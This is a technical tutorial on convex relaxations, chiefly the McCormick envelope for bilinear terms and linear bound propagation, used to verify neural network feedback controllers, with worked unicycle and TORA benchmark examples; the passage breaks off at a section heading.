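# Convex relaxations for verifying neural network controllers over long horizons

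## What is being proved, and where do products of variables arise?

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system in which a neural network reads the current state and computes the control input. Engineers have studied neural networks as controllers since the 1960s, and such loops now control drones, cars and legged robots. Test runs show how a loop behaves only from the starting states tested. Formal verification aims for a proof that covers every allowed starting state and disturbance over a fixed number of control steps, called the horizon.

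For a nonlinear loop, computing the exact set of reachable states is usually intractable, so verifiers enclose it in larger sets with simpler shapes. They often obtain these sets from convex relaxations. A convex relaxation of a nonconvex constraint is a convex set that contains every point satisfying the constraint, and a computer can optimise over it efficiently. The relaxation also contains points that violate the constraint, and this looseness is hard to reduce for products of two uncertain quantities. Such products are common in models of cars and drones, because a vehicle's position changes at a rate equal to its speed times the cosine or sine of its heading. The standard relaxation of a product is the McCormick envelope, which consists of four linear inequalities that hold over a box of values.

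### The loop and its two properties

In discrete time the loop is

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\, u(x(t))\big),$$

where $x(t)$ is the vector of state variables at step $t$, $u$ is the neural network, and $f$ is a model of the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. Most formulations add a disturbance. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use the form

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \delta\,\big(F(x(t)) + B\,u(x(t)) + \varepsilon(t)\big).$$

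Here $\delta$ is the length of a time step, $F$ describes the plant's own motion, the matrix $B$ maps the network's outputs to the state variables they affect, and $\varepsilon(t)$ can take any value in a bounded set $E$.

The reachable set $R_t$ contains every state the loop can be in at step $t$. It starts as the initial set, $R_0 = I$, and each later $R_{t+1}$ collects the successors of all states in $R_t$ under all disturbances in $E$. Two properties matter over a horizon of $T$ steps:

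- Avoid: $R_t \cap A(t) = \emptyset$ for every $t$ from 0 to $T$, where $A(t)$ is the set of unsafe states at step $t$.
- Reach: for every starting state in $I$ there is a step $t \le T$ at which the loop is inside a goal set $G$, whatever the disturbance did.

The reach property allows different starting states to enter $G$ at different times. Tools often prove a stronger and simpler property, that all of $R_t$ lies inside $G$ at one particular step.

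Both properties concern the model, and only at the sampling instants. If the real plant moves continuously, a discrete-time proof does not cover what happens between steps, and $f$ may only approximate the true motion.

### What an over-approximation can prove

An over-approximation $\hat R_t$ is a computed set that contains $R_t$. If $\hat R_t$ does not intersect $A(t)$, then neither does $R_t$, and the avoid property holds at that step. A method is sound if its computed sets always contain the true ones. A sound method never proves a false property, but it may fail to prove some true ones.

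An overlap between $\hat R_t$ and the unsafe region does not prove that the system is unsafe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no trajectory visits. If $\hat R_t$ lies wholly inside $A(t)$, however, every trajectory is unsafe at that step. Whether a safe system can be verified can depend heavily on the tool. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) compares its own tool, OvertPoly, with the established tool CORA on TORA, a benchmark involving a cart with a rotating mass. The task is to prove that all four state variables stay between −2 and 2. CORA computed a final set about 900 times the volume of OvertPoly's and could not prove the property, while OvertPoly proved that the same loop was safe.

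To prove danger, a verifier needs an actual trajectory, with one starting state and one sequence of disturbances that lead into $A(t)$. Simulation can find such a trajectory but can never rule one out, because it tries only finitely many. Practical tools therefore both search for violations and try to prove that none exist. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the verifier usually starts with a gradient-based search for a counterexample, then computes sound bounds once, then repeatedly splits the input region and computes new bounds on each piece. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" result means that the bounds were too loose to prove the property within the time limit and no violation was found, and it is not even weak evidence of danger or safety.

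### Two elementary bounds

Interval arithmetic replaces each uncertain number by a lower and an upper limit. To add two intervals, add the limits. To multiply them, form the four products of limits and keep the smallest and the largest:

$$[a,b]\cdot[c,d] = \big[\min(ac,ad,bc,bd),\ \max(ac,ad,bc,bd)\big].$$

When $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, both factors of $x(1-x)$ also lie in $[0,1]$, so interval arithmetic gives $[0,1]$ for the product. The true maximum is 0.25, at $x = 0.5$. Interval multiplication is exact when the two factors vary independently, but here the second falls as the first rises, and intervals cannot represent that dependence.

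The other elementary bound concerns the network. Most controllers in this literature use the ReLU activation, $y = \max(z, 0)$, where $z$ is the neuron's weighted input. If the limits $l \le z \le u$ have the same sign, the neuron is either always off or always linear and needs no relaxation. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and the tightest convex relaxation of its graph is a triangle:

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge z,\qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

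For $z$ between −1 and 3, the upper line is $y \le 0.75\,(z+1)$. The relaxation gap, the distance between the function and its bound, is widest at $z = 0$, where the neuron outputs 0 but the relaxation allows values up to 0.75. Methods that use only one lower line require $y \ge \alpha z$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues leave the choice of $\alpha$ open.

A mixed-integer linear program, meaning a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent the network exactly. It gives each unstable neuron a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Letting that variable take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again. Solving the exact program for a ReLU network is NP-complete. The relaxation takes less computation, but *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) notes that convex relaxations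 become less tight as the input set grows.

### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Much of the work on network verification treats the network in isolation, for instance by checking whether an image classifier keeps its label under small changes to the image. That kind of guarantee is not enough for a controller, because the behavior of the closed loop also depends on the plant. For example, the network $u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ computes $-x$, so its output stays in $[-1,1]$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$, and small input changes cause equally small output changes. In the plant $x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5\,u$, this controller halves the state at every step, but in the plant $x(t+1) = x(t) + 3\,u$, it flips the state's sign and doubles its magnitude at every step.

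Including the plant does not fully solve the problem if the analysis keeps only the range of the network's outputs. In the first of those loops, if $x$ starts in $[-1,1]$, the network's output also lies in $[-1,1]$. Interval arithmetic then gives a next state in $[-1.5, 1.5]$, so the computed set grows. The true next state lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ because the control always pushes against the state, which the output range alone does not capture.

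Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, ran into this problem on a continuous-time version of TORA whose controller has 300 neurons in three hidden layers. They first combined a tool that propagates sets of states through the differential equation with one that computes the range of the network's outputs. From an initial box only 0.01 wide in each variable, the error grew beyond tolerance after two control steps. They then replaced the network at each step with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, which preserves the link between state and control, and the analysis ran past 20 steps. The first method failed on all ten of their main benchmarks. Everett explains that, in general, conservatism about the network's outputs compounds with time because those outputs influence its inputs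 at the next step.

### Where products enter

An ordinary ReLU network creates no products of variables because each layer multiplies uncertain activations by fixed weights, which is a linear operation. Bilinear terms, which are products of two variables, come from four other sources.

The plant is the most common one. A vehicle with speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ changes its horizontal position by

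$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \delta\, v(t)\cos\theta(t).$$

The cosine is a nonlinear function of one variable, so a verifier can bound it separately. Writing $c = \cos\theta$ leaves the bilinear term $v\,c$. Models of flying vehicles have many more bilinear terms. The 17-variable quadrotor model in Dutta and colleagues contains terms such as $rv - qw$, in which rotation rates multiply velocities.

Plants can also multiply state by control. In Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, the model includes

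$$z^+ = A_0 z + B_0 u + \tilde D\,(z \otimes u) + \dots,$$

where $z$ is the state, $z^+$ the next state, and $z \otimes u$ the list of every product $z_i u_j$. Such models arise when engineers learn an unknown system from data, and the omitted terms contain neural networks that multiply the state as well. The additive form in *Closing the Loop* has no place for a term like $z_i u_j$, since there the control enters only through the constant matrix $B$. Results for one class of plant therefore do not carry over to the other automatically.

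Uncertain parameters are another source. If a mass or friction coefficient $p$ is known only to lie in some range, even a linear plant becomes

$$x(t+1) = F(p)\,x(t),$$

and every uncertain entry of $F(p)$ multiplies a state variable. In the scalar case, a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 times a state between 1 and 2 gives a next state between 0.9 and 2.2. A real mass keeps one value throughout the run. An analysis that only remembers its range lets it change at every step, which is sound but pessimistic. Shah and Cortés also use this structure in the opposite direction: they rewrite a nonlinear function $f(x)$ as $\Delta(x)\,x$ and treat the matrix $\Delta$ as if it were uncertain. That makes their design problem convex, and they accept the added conservatism as its cost.

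Some controllers do contain products. In a gated layer one signal scales another,

$$y_i = \sigma(a_i(x))\; b_i(x),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are linear in the layer's input $x$ and $\sigma$ squashes its argument to between 0 and 1. Attention layers, the building block of transformers, multiply twice. They compute scores as products of two input-dependent vectors, turn the scores into weights with a softmax, and then multiply those weights by a third input-dependent vector. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe accepts such networks, since elementwise multiplication, matrix multiplication and softmax are among its supported operators. The benchmark controllers in *Polyhedral Enclosures* and in Dutta and colleagues are plain ReLU networks, though, so in those experiments the products come from the plant.

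The last source is the safety argument itself. Some proofs avoid a fixed horizon by means of a certificate, an energy-like function $V$ that must decrease along every trajectory. In continuous time, where $\dot x = f(x, u(x))$, the condition reads

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x, u(x)) \le -\kappa\, V(x)$$

for some rate $\kappa > 0$. The left side is a sum of products, each a slope of $V$ times a component of the dynamics. If $V$ is also a neural network, both factors are complicated functions of the same $x$, and bounding them separately repeats the mistake of the $x(1-x)$ example on a larger scale. The discrete-time condition compares $V$ at successive states and needs no gradient, so this particular product disappears, although any products inside $f$ remain.

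### The unicycle benchmark

A simple car model shows these difficulties at a manageable size. Dutta and colleagues posed it in continuous time, and it later became part of the ARCH competition, an annual comparison of verification tools. The discrete-time version in Akinwande and colleagues (*Polyhedral Enclosures*) has four state variables: position $x$ and $y$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$. With $\delta = 0.2$ seconds, each step applies

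$$
\begin{aligned}
x(t+1) &= x(t) + 0.2\,v(t)\cos\theta(t), & \theta(t+1) &= \theta(t) + 0.2\,u_\theta(t),\\
y(t+1) &= y(t) + 0.2\,v(t)\sin\theta(t), & v(t+1) &= v(t) + 0.2\,\big(u_v(t) + \varepsilon(t)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

A network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons computes $u_\theta$ and $u_v$ from all four state variables. The disturbance $\varepsilon$ is at most $10^{-4}$ in size, and the horizon is 50 steps, or 10 seconds. The task is to prove that the car reaches a goal box around the origin, with no unsafe set to avoid.

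| State variable | Initial range | Goal range | Goal width ÷ initial width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | [9.5, 9.55] | [−0.6, 0.6] | 24 |
| $y$ | [−4.5, −4.45] | [−0.2, 0.2] | 8 |
| $\theta$ (radians) | [2.1, 2.11] | [−0.06, 0.06] | 12 |
| $v$ | [1.5, 1.51] | [−0.3, 0.3] | 60 |

In the unicycle benchmark, the network is easier to handle than the dynamics. In one of their tests, Akinwande and colleagues count only five unstable neurons in the unicycle controller, against as many as 126 in TORA's. In the original continuous-time analysis, Dutta and colleagues needed 1,081 seconds for the unicycle and less than a minute for each of the other nine benchmarks in the same table. Propagating sets through the differential equation took 98.3% of the unicycle's time. Part of that time is due to their settings, since they used polynomials of order 30 for the unicycle and of order 4 or 5 for the other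 benchmarks.

We can work out the first step by hand. For headings in $[2.1, 2.11]$ the cosine lies between −0.5135 and −0.5048. Multiplying by a speed in $[1.5, 1.51]$ gives a horizontal velocity between −0.7753 and −0.7573, so after 0.2 seconds $x$ lies in about $[9.345, 9.399]$. The same calculation with the sine puts $y$ in about $[-4.243, -4.189]$. These ranges are exact because speed and heading vary independently in the initial box. From the second step on, they no longer vary independently, because the network's outputs depend on all four variables. The position also depends on the initial speed and heading, and a box cannot represent any of these dependencies.

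The table's last column gives the maximum allowed growth of the computed box. In $y$, the box may widen by at most a factor of 8 over 50 steps, an average of about 4.2% per step, even if it ends up perfectly centred on the goal. The first step widens it by 6.5%. That growth also occurs in the true reachable set, which a good controller will later shrink, but the proof succeeds only if the computed box shrinks too.

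## What is the McCormick envelope, and how loose is it over a wide region?

The hand calculation of the unicycle's first step gave the exact range of speed times cosine, but only as a minimum and a maximum. A verifier often needs bounds on the product that vary with its two factors, so that it can combine them with other constraints on those factors. The McCormick envelope provides such bounds. Garth McCormick published it in 1976 as part of a general method for nonconvex optimisation. In *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains*, Göß, Krause and colleagues (2026) call the resulting relaxation a standard component of modern global optimisation solvers.

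### The four inequalities

Let $x$ lie in $[x_L, x_U]$ and $y$ in $[y_L, y_U]$, and write $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ for the widths of the two intervals. Inside this box the quantities $x - x_L$, $x_U - x$, $y - y_L$ and $y_U - y$ are never negative. Multiplying one that contains $x$ by one that contains $y$ therefore gives another nonnegative quantity, for example

$$(x - x_L)(y - y_L) = xy - x_L\,y - y_L\,x + x_L y_L \ge 0.$$

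The only nonlinear term here is $xy$. Moving the other terms to the right-hand side gives a lower bound on $xy$ that is linear in $x$ and $y$. The other three pairings work the same way, and with $w$ standing for the product the results are

$$
\begin{aligned}
w &\ge x_L\,y + y_L\,x - x_L y_L, & w &\ge x_U\,y + y_U\,x - x_U y_U,\\
w &\le x_U\,y + y_L\,x - x_U y_L, & w &\le x_L\,y + y_U\,x - x_L y_U.
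\end{aligned}
$$

The verifier drops the equation $w = xy$ and keeps these four inequalities. Every true triple $(x, y, xy)$ satisfies them, so the replacement is sound. On the unit square they reduce to $w \ge 0$, $w \ge x + y - 1$, $w \le x$ and $w \le y$. At $x = y = 0.5$ they allow any $w$ between 0 and 0.5, while the true product is 0.25.

The derivation also gives the error of each plane. The first lower plane lies below the product by exactly $(x - x_L)(y - y_L)$, which is zero along the edges $x = x_L$ and $y = y_L$. The second lower plane is exact along the other two edges, and the two upper planes together are also exact along all four edges. The envelope is therefore exact on the whole boundary of the box and loose only inside it. Some network verifiers, such as the one in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), keep only one lower and one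 upper plane, so their bounds are also loose on part of the boundary.

### Why no convex relaxation of a single product is tighter

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. Al-Khayyal and Falk showed in 1983 that the McCormick inequalities describe the convex hull of the product's graph over the box.

First rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1, with $s = (x - x_L)/\Delta x$ and $t = (y - y_L)/\Delta y$. (If either width is zero, the product is already linear.) Then

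$$xy = x_L y_L + y_L\,\Delta x\, s + x_L\,\Delta y\, t + \Delta x\,\Delta y\; st.$$

Only the last term is nonlinear, so it is enough to find the hull of $p = st$ over the unit square. Take any point $(s, t, p)$ that satisfies the four inequalities and give each corner of the square a weight:

| Corner $(s, t)$ | Product at the corner | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | $p$ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | $s - p$ |
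| (0, 1) | 0 | $t - p$ |
| (0, 0) | 0 | $1 - s - t + p$ |

The weights sum to 1, and they are nonnegative exactly when the four inequalities $p \ge 0$, $p \le s$, $p \le t$ and $p \ge s + t - 1$ hold. The weighted average of the corners has first coordinate $p + (s - p) = s$, second coordinate $p + (t - p) = t$ and product value $p$. So every point the relaxation allows is a weighted average of four points on the graph, and any convex set that contains the graph must contain that average. The relaxation is convex and contains the graph, so it is the graph's convex hull.

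The 2021 paper *Set characterizations and convex extensions for geometric convex-hull proofs* illustrates the limits with two subsets of an interval of length 1. Let $s$ and $t$ be the lengths of the subsets, and let $p$ be the length of their overlap. The overlap can be no longer than the shorter subset, and it must be at least $s + t - 1$ because the union of the subsets cannot be longer than 1. Different placements of the subsets give every value of $p$ in between.

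### The size of the gap

In the rescaled variables, the product lies above its lower bound by $\min\{st,\ (1-s)(1-t)\}$ and below its upper bound by $\min\{s(1-t),\ t(1-s)\}$. The smaller of two nonnegative numbers is at most the square root of their product. In both cases that product is $s(1-s)\,t(1-t)$, which is at most 1/16, so neither gap exceeds 1/4. Both reach 1/4 at $s = t = 1/2$ and nowhere else. In the original variables, the largest gap on each side is

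$$\frac{\Delta x\,\Delta y}{4},$$

at the centre of the box.

The average gap is a third of that. On the lower side, $st$ is the smaller expression when $s + t \le 1$, and the other half of the square mirrors this one. The mean gap over the unit square is therefore

$$2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^{1-s} st\; dt\, ds = 2\cdot\frac{1}{24} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

Reflecting the square left to right gives the same mean for the upper side.

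These formulas depend only on the widths of the two factors' intervals, so a factor between 100 and 101 produces the same absolute gap as one between 0 and 1. Halving both widths divides the largest gap by four, which is why verifiers split boxes or fit piecewise envelopes. Halving only one width divides it by two, and if either width is zero, the gap disappears.

### When the gap affects a proof

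The envelope adds no looseness if a proof uses only the range of one product over a box. The product $xy$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its extreme values occur at corners of the box. Every point in the envelope is a weighted average of the corner points, so its value lies between the smallest and largest corner values. Interval multiplication gives the same exact range.

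Adding linear terms in the same variables does not loosen the bounds either, provided the verifier uses all four inequalities together. On the unit square, $xy - x$ runs from −1 to 0. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and returns $[-1, 1]$. The envelope includes $w \le x$, so $w - x$ cannot be positive, and $w \ge 0$ with $x \le 1$ gives the lower bound of −1. The bounds are exact for any linear terms in $x$ and $y$ because the envelope is the convex hull of the product's graph, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

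The gap matters when a further constraint or another nonlinear term involves the same variables. For the earlier example, $x(1-x)$ on $[0,1]$, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 1 against a true maximum of 0.25. Setting $y = 1 - x$ and relaxing the product $xy$ gives $w \le x$ and $w \le 1 - x$, so $w$ is at most 0.5. The envelope removes two-thirds of the interval method's error, and the remaining error is exactly $\Delta x\,\Delta y/4$ because the line $y = 1 - x$ passes through the centre of the box.

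The hull proof does not help here because the pair $(x, y)$ no longer ranges over a full box. *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes* (2023) notes, for flow problems, that the McCormick inequalities fail to give the hull over domains more complicated than a box and often lead to weak bounds. One remedy is to compute the envelope over the actual domain. Göß and colleagues do this for arbitrary polygons, including nonconvex ones, and show that the lower envelope consists of finitely many pieces with linear, quadratic or rational formulas. In tests on a public library of optimisation problems, they added constraints derived from polygons with only horizontal and vertical edges. The initial relaxations became tighter and the solver explored fewer subproblems overall, but solving times stayed about the same.

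The unicycle's position update adds $0.2\,v\cos\theta$ to $x$. If a verifier encloses the state in a fresh box at each step, then $x$, $v$ and $\theta$ vary independently within it, and interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of the next $x$ over that box. The envelope gives the same range despite its gap. It becomes useful when the verifier tracks how the new position depends on speed and heading, for instance because the network takes all three as inputs at the next step. The gap is then the error introduced by representing that dependence in linear form.

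### Speed times cosine in the unicycle

In the benchmark's initial box, the speed has width 0.01 and the cosine of the heading has width 0.0086. The largest gap for $v\cos\theta$ is therefore

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.0086}{4} \approx 2\times 10^{-5}.$$

That is about 0.1% of the width of the product's range, and after the time step of 0.2 it amounts to about $4\times 10^{-6}$ in position.

When both widths grow to 1, with speeds in $[1, 2]$ and headings in $[1.6, 2.6]$, the cosine runs from about −0.857 to −0.029, and the gap becomes $1 \times 0.828/4 \approx 0.2$. Making the widths about 100 times larger has made the gap nearly 10,000 times larger. The gap is now about 12% of the width of the product's range and corresponds to 0.04 in position for a single step. For comparison, the goal box allows $x$ to deviate from zero by at most 0.6.

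These figures treat $c = \cos\theta$ as an ordinary variable, but the verifier also needs a separate relaxation to relate $c$ to $\theta$. The cosine is convex between $\pi/2$ and $3\pi/2$, so on both heading intervals it lies below the straight line joining its end values, and that line is the best concave upper bound. The line is too high by at most about $6\times 10^{-6}$ on the narrow interval and by up to 0.063 on the wide one, and the speed then multiplies this error.

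The error from approximating $\cos\theta$ with a line adds to the error from the McCormick envelope. At speed 1.5 and heading 2.1, the true value of $v\cos\theta$ is −0.757. Putting the line's value into the McCormick upper bound gives −0.458, which is 0.30 too high. About two-thirds of that gap comes from relaxing the product.

The car's heading must fall from about 2.1 to within 0.06 of zero, so it passes through $\pi/2$. A heading interval that contains $\pi/2$ covers both a concave and a convex stretch of the cosine. The line joining the cosine's values at the ends of the interval may then cross the curve, in which case the verifier has to use a line that touches the concave part instead. This changes the bounds on the cosine but not the McCormick inequalities.

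### Products of three variables and nested expressions

For $xyz$, the usual approach is to introduce $w = xy$, bound it with the four inequalities, and then apply them again to $u = wz$. On the unit cube this still gives the convex hull, with bounds $u \le \min\{x, y, z\}$ and $u \ge \max\{0,\ x + y + z - 2\}$.

The hull property fails as soon as we shift the cube. Let all three variables lie in $[1, 2]$ and look at the centre, where each equals 1.5 and the true product is 3.375. The first round allows $w$ to be anywhere from 2 to 2.5. For the second round $w$ has the range $[1, 4]$, and the lower bounds on $u$ are

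$$u \ge 1\cdot 1.5 + 1\cdot w - 1 = w + 0.5, \qquad u \ge 4\cdot 1.5 + 2\cdot w - 8 = 2w - 2.$$

With $w = 2$ the larger of them is 2.5, so the relaxation allows $u = 2.5$. The hull's lower limit at the centre is 3.0, which is the average of the product over the six corners where one or two of the variables equal 2. The product is 2 or 4 at these corners. Repeated application leaves a gap of 0.875 below the product, compared with 0.375 for the hull.

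The extra looseness comes from treating $w$ as a free variable in the second round. The value 2.5 requires an average in which $w = 4$ has weight 1/3 and $w = 1$ has weight 2/3. But $w = 4$ requires $x = y = 2$, and $w = 1$ requires $x = y = 1$, so $x$ would average 4/3 rather than 1.5. The second round uses only the value and range of $w$, so it cannot exclude this combination. Explicit formulas for the hull of a three-variable product exist, as Kumar and Bajaj (2026) note in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization*, but a verifier has to implement them as a separate case.

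A repeated variable causes a similar loss. If $x^2$ is treated as $x$ times $x$ over an interval of width $h$, the lower bounds are the tangents at the two ends and the upper bound is the line between the end values. Because $x^2$ is already convex, it needs no lower relaxation, yet the tangents lie $h^2/4$ below the curve at the midpoint. *Compact mixed-integer programming relaxations in quadratic optimization* (2020) gives the area of this relaxed region as $h^3/4$. That is 50% larger than the convex hull of the curve, which has area $h^3/6$.

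Relaxing each product in a sum as tightly as possible can also fail to give the convex hull of the sum, even over a box. Boland, Dey and colleagues (2015) give an exact test in *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull*. The test uses a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between two variables whenever their product appears in the sum, marked with the sign of its coefficient. Relaxing term by term gives the hull if and only if every cycle has an even number of positive edges and an even number of negative edges. The theorem is stated for the unit box, but the test applies to any box because rescaling only adds linear terms and multiplies the coefficients by positive widths.

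The quadrotor term $rv - qw$ passes, because its drawing consists of two separate lines and has no loop. A plant that multiplies several state variables by several controls may fail. In

$$z_1u_1 + z_1u_2 + z_2u_1 - z_2u_2$$

the four lines form a single loop with three positive signs and one negative. With every variable between 0 and 1, the term-by-term relaxation at the centre has a total thickness of 2, measured from its lower to its upper bound. By the formula in Boland and colleagues, the hull's thickness there is 1. With only one control input no loop can form, and the relaxation is exact whatever the signs.

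For large, dense sums the loss can grow without limit. Boland and colleagues prove that if every pair of $n$ variables appears with a random sign, the relaxation at the centre is at least $\sqrt{n}/4$ times as thick as the hull, with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows. They also construct examples where the ratio is at least $\sqrt{n}/3$ for all $n \ge 18$, which is about 1.4 at 18 variables and 3.3 at 100. Vehicle models have few variables and multiply only some of the pairs, so this loss is likely to be modest for them. Relaxing several products jointly can reduce it.

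McCormick's original method goes beyond products of plain variables. It builds a relaxation of any expression made from sums, products and functions of one variable by working outward from the innermost part. Suppose that $v$ and $c$ are themselves expressions in the state, each with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. The first McCormick inequality for their product is

$$w \ge v_L\,c + c_L\,v - v_L c_L.$$

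In the unicycle's initial box, $v_L$ is positive, so the rule puts the lower bound of $c$ into the first term. Since $c_L$ is negative, it puts the upper bound of $v$ into the second. For a function of one variable applied to an inner expression, such as the cosine of a computed heading, the verifier takes a convex lower bound of the outer function and evaluates it at the middle of three numbers: the inner expression's lower bound, its upper bound, and the point where the outer bound is smallest. The relaxations these rules produce, called McCormick relaxations, are always valid but generally looser than the convex hull.

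### How fast the gap closes as the box shrinks

*Convergence rate of McCormick relaxations* (Bompadre and Mitsos, 2011) analyzes how quickly such relaxations tighten as the box shrinks. A relaxation has pointwise convergence of order $\gamma$ if there is a constant $\tau$ such that, on every box of diameter $d$ inside the region considered, the gap is at most $\tau d^{\gamma}$ at every point. For a single product, the largest gap is $\Delta x\,\Delta y/4$, which is at most $d^2/8$, so the McCormick envelope has order 2.

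No convex relaxation of a smooth nonlinear function can avoid error that grows with the square of the region's width. The function must curve along some direction. If it curves upward, for example, a concave upper bound must lie on or above the straight line between any two points of the graph along that direction, and the height of that line above the curve grows with the square of the distance between the points.

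Interval arithmetic generally has order 1, and its first-order error appears when variables repeat. Consider proving that $x^2 + y^2 - 2xy$ is nonnegative when both variables lie in $[1, 1+h]$. The expression equals $(x-y)^2$, so its true minimum is 0. Interval arithmetic takes the smallest value of each square and the largest value of the product, which gives $2 - 2(1+h)^2 = -4h - 2h^2$. A convex relaxation can keep the squares, which are already convex, and replace only the product with its McCormick envelope. The relaxation's minimum is $-h^2/2$, which is below the true minimum by twice the envelope's largest gap.

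| Width $h$ | True minimum | Interval bound | Bound with the McCormick envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −6 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.0402 | −0.00005 |

Making the region ten times narrower reduces the error of the interval bound by a factor of 10 to 14 and that of the envelope by a factor of 100. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable in the safety argument, a width of 0.1 is small enough with the envelope, whereas interval arithmetic needs a width of about 0.0025.

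For nested expressions second order holds only under conditions. Bompadre and Mitsos assume that both factors are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their slopes are bounded, and that the intervals used for their ranges converge with order at least 1. If the relaxations of the two factors have pointwise orders $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, both at least 1, the relaxed product has order

$$\min\{\gamma_1,\ \gamma_2,\ 2\}.$$

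So the weaker factor limits the result. One of their examples is $(1+z)(1-z)$ for $z$ in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, with constant lower and upper bounds on each factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the product rule gives $[0.81, 1.21]$, while the true range is $[0.99, 1]$. The constant bounds are the exact extremes of each factor, but the error still shrinks only linearly with $\varepsilon$. If we keep the factors as linear functions of $z$ instead, the same four inequalities give $[0.99, 1.01]$. A verifier that multiplies a state variable by a network's output, and keeps only the range of that output, has the same problem as the first calculation.

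An order of convergence describes small boxes and can be a poor guide to wide ones, which matter when reachable sets are loose. The αBB method, another standard relaxation, also has order 2. It makes a smooth function convex by adding a quadratic term that is negative inside the box and zero at its corners. For $xy$, with the same coefficient for both variables, its largest gap is $(\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2)/8$. On a square this equals the McCormick gap, but on a box with sides 1 and 0.01 it is 0.125, fifty times the McCormick value of 0.0025. In two of the numerical examples in Bompadre and Mitsos, αBB was looser than McCormick on large boxes and tighter on small ones once they recalculated its coefficient for each box.

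Kumar and Bajaj reach order 3 by giving up convexity. Their lower bound is a second-order Taylor expansion minus a cubic term in the distance from the expansion point. If the cubic coefficient is large enough, the bound is concave along each coordinate. Its minimum over a box then occurs at a corner, so the solver only has to evaluate the corners. On 130 test problems, the method explored fewer subproblems and took less computing time than αBB and an earlier corner-based bound. A box in $n$ variables has $2^n$ corners, which is only 16 for the unicycle's four state variables but doubles with each added variable. The method also needs a function whose second derivatives change at a bounded rate, but a ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks.

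Kinks also limit how quickly McCormick relaxations tighten as the box shrinks. If a neuron's input ranges over $[-h/2, h/2]$, the gap of the triangle relaxation at zero is $h/4$, which shrinks only in proportion to the width. Bompadre and Mitsos find the same first-order behavior for the absolute value on intervals that contain zero. When a plant multiplies a state variable by the output of a ReLU controller, the guaranteed convergence order therefore drops to 1 on any box that contains a kink. On a box with no kinks, the network is linear, and the product's relaxation is second order again if the verifier uses that linear formula.

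## How do neural network verifiers bound products?

Most fast verifiers use linear bound propagation, which some papers call LiRPA or CROWN-style bounding. For every nonlinear operation, the verifier keeps one linear function below the true value and one above it. It then substitutes these functions into one another, working back from the output, until the output's bounds are linear in the inputs. For a product, the verifier keeps one plane below and one above, whereas the McCormick envelope has two on each side.

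### A worked example

Take one step of a small feedback loop. The state $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, the controller is a single neuron $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the plant multiplies the control by an uncertain gain $g$ between 0.5 and 1:

$$x^+ = x - g\,u.$$

When $x$ is negative, the controller outputs 0, so the state does not change. When $x$ is positive, the next state $x^+$ is $(1-g)\,x$. The true range of $x^+$ is therefore $[-1, 0.5]$. Interval arithmetic bounds $gu$ by $[0,1]$ independently of $x$, which gives $[-2, 1]$ for $x^+$.

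Linear bound propagation treats the controller and the plant as one network with inputs $x$ and $g$. It needs a range for the inputs of each nonlinear operation before it can choose linear bounds. Here the ranges are easy to read off, but in a deep network each one takes a propagation of its own, with the inner quantity treated as the output. With $p = gu$, one possible choice of bounds is:

| Operation | Ranges of its inputs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
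|---|---|---|---|
| $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $x \in [-1,1]$ | $u \ge x$ | $u \le 0.5x + 0.5$ |
| $p = g\,u$ | $g \in [0.5,1]$, $u \in [0,1]$ | $p \ge 0.5u$ | $p \le u$ |

To bound the next state $x^+ = x - p$ from above, the verifier substitutes lower bounds for variables with negative coefficients. Replacing $p$ with its lower bound $0.5u$ gives $x^+ \le x - 0.5u$. Replacing $u$ with its lower bound $x$ then gives $x^+ \le x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, which is at most 0.5 over the input box.

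The smallest next state comes from the upper bounds, by the same rule. This gives first $x^+ \ge x - u$ and then $x^+ \ge x - (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x - 0.5$, which is at least −1. The resulting interval $[-1, 0.5]$ is exact. Propagation removed all of the interval method's error because $x$ stayed a variable until the end, which let the control's dependence on the state cancel part of the state.

In a larger network, the verifier does this for whole layers at once. Suppose it has reached the bound $h \ge \sum_j a_j z_j + c$, where the $z_j$ are the outputs of some layer. It replaces each $z_j$ with its lower bound if $a_j$ is positive and with its upper bound if $a_j$ is negative. Once only the inputs $x_j$ remain, each with midpoint $m_j$ and half-width $r_j$, the smallest value over the box is

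$$\sum_j a_j m_j - \sum_j |a_j|\, r_j + c.$$

### Which single plane?

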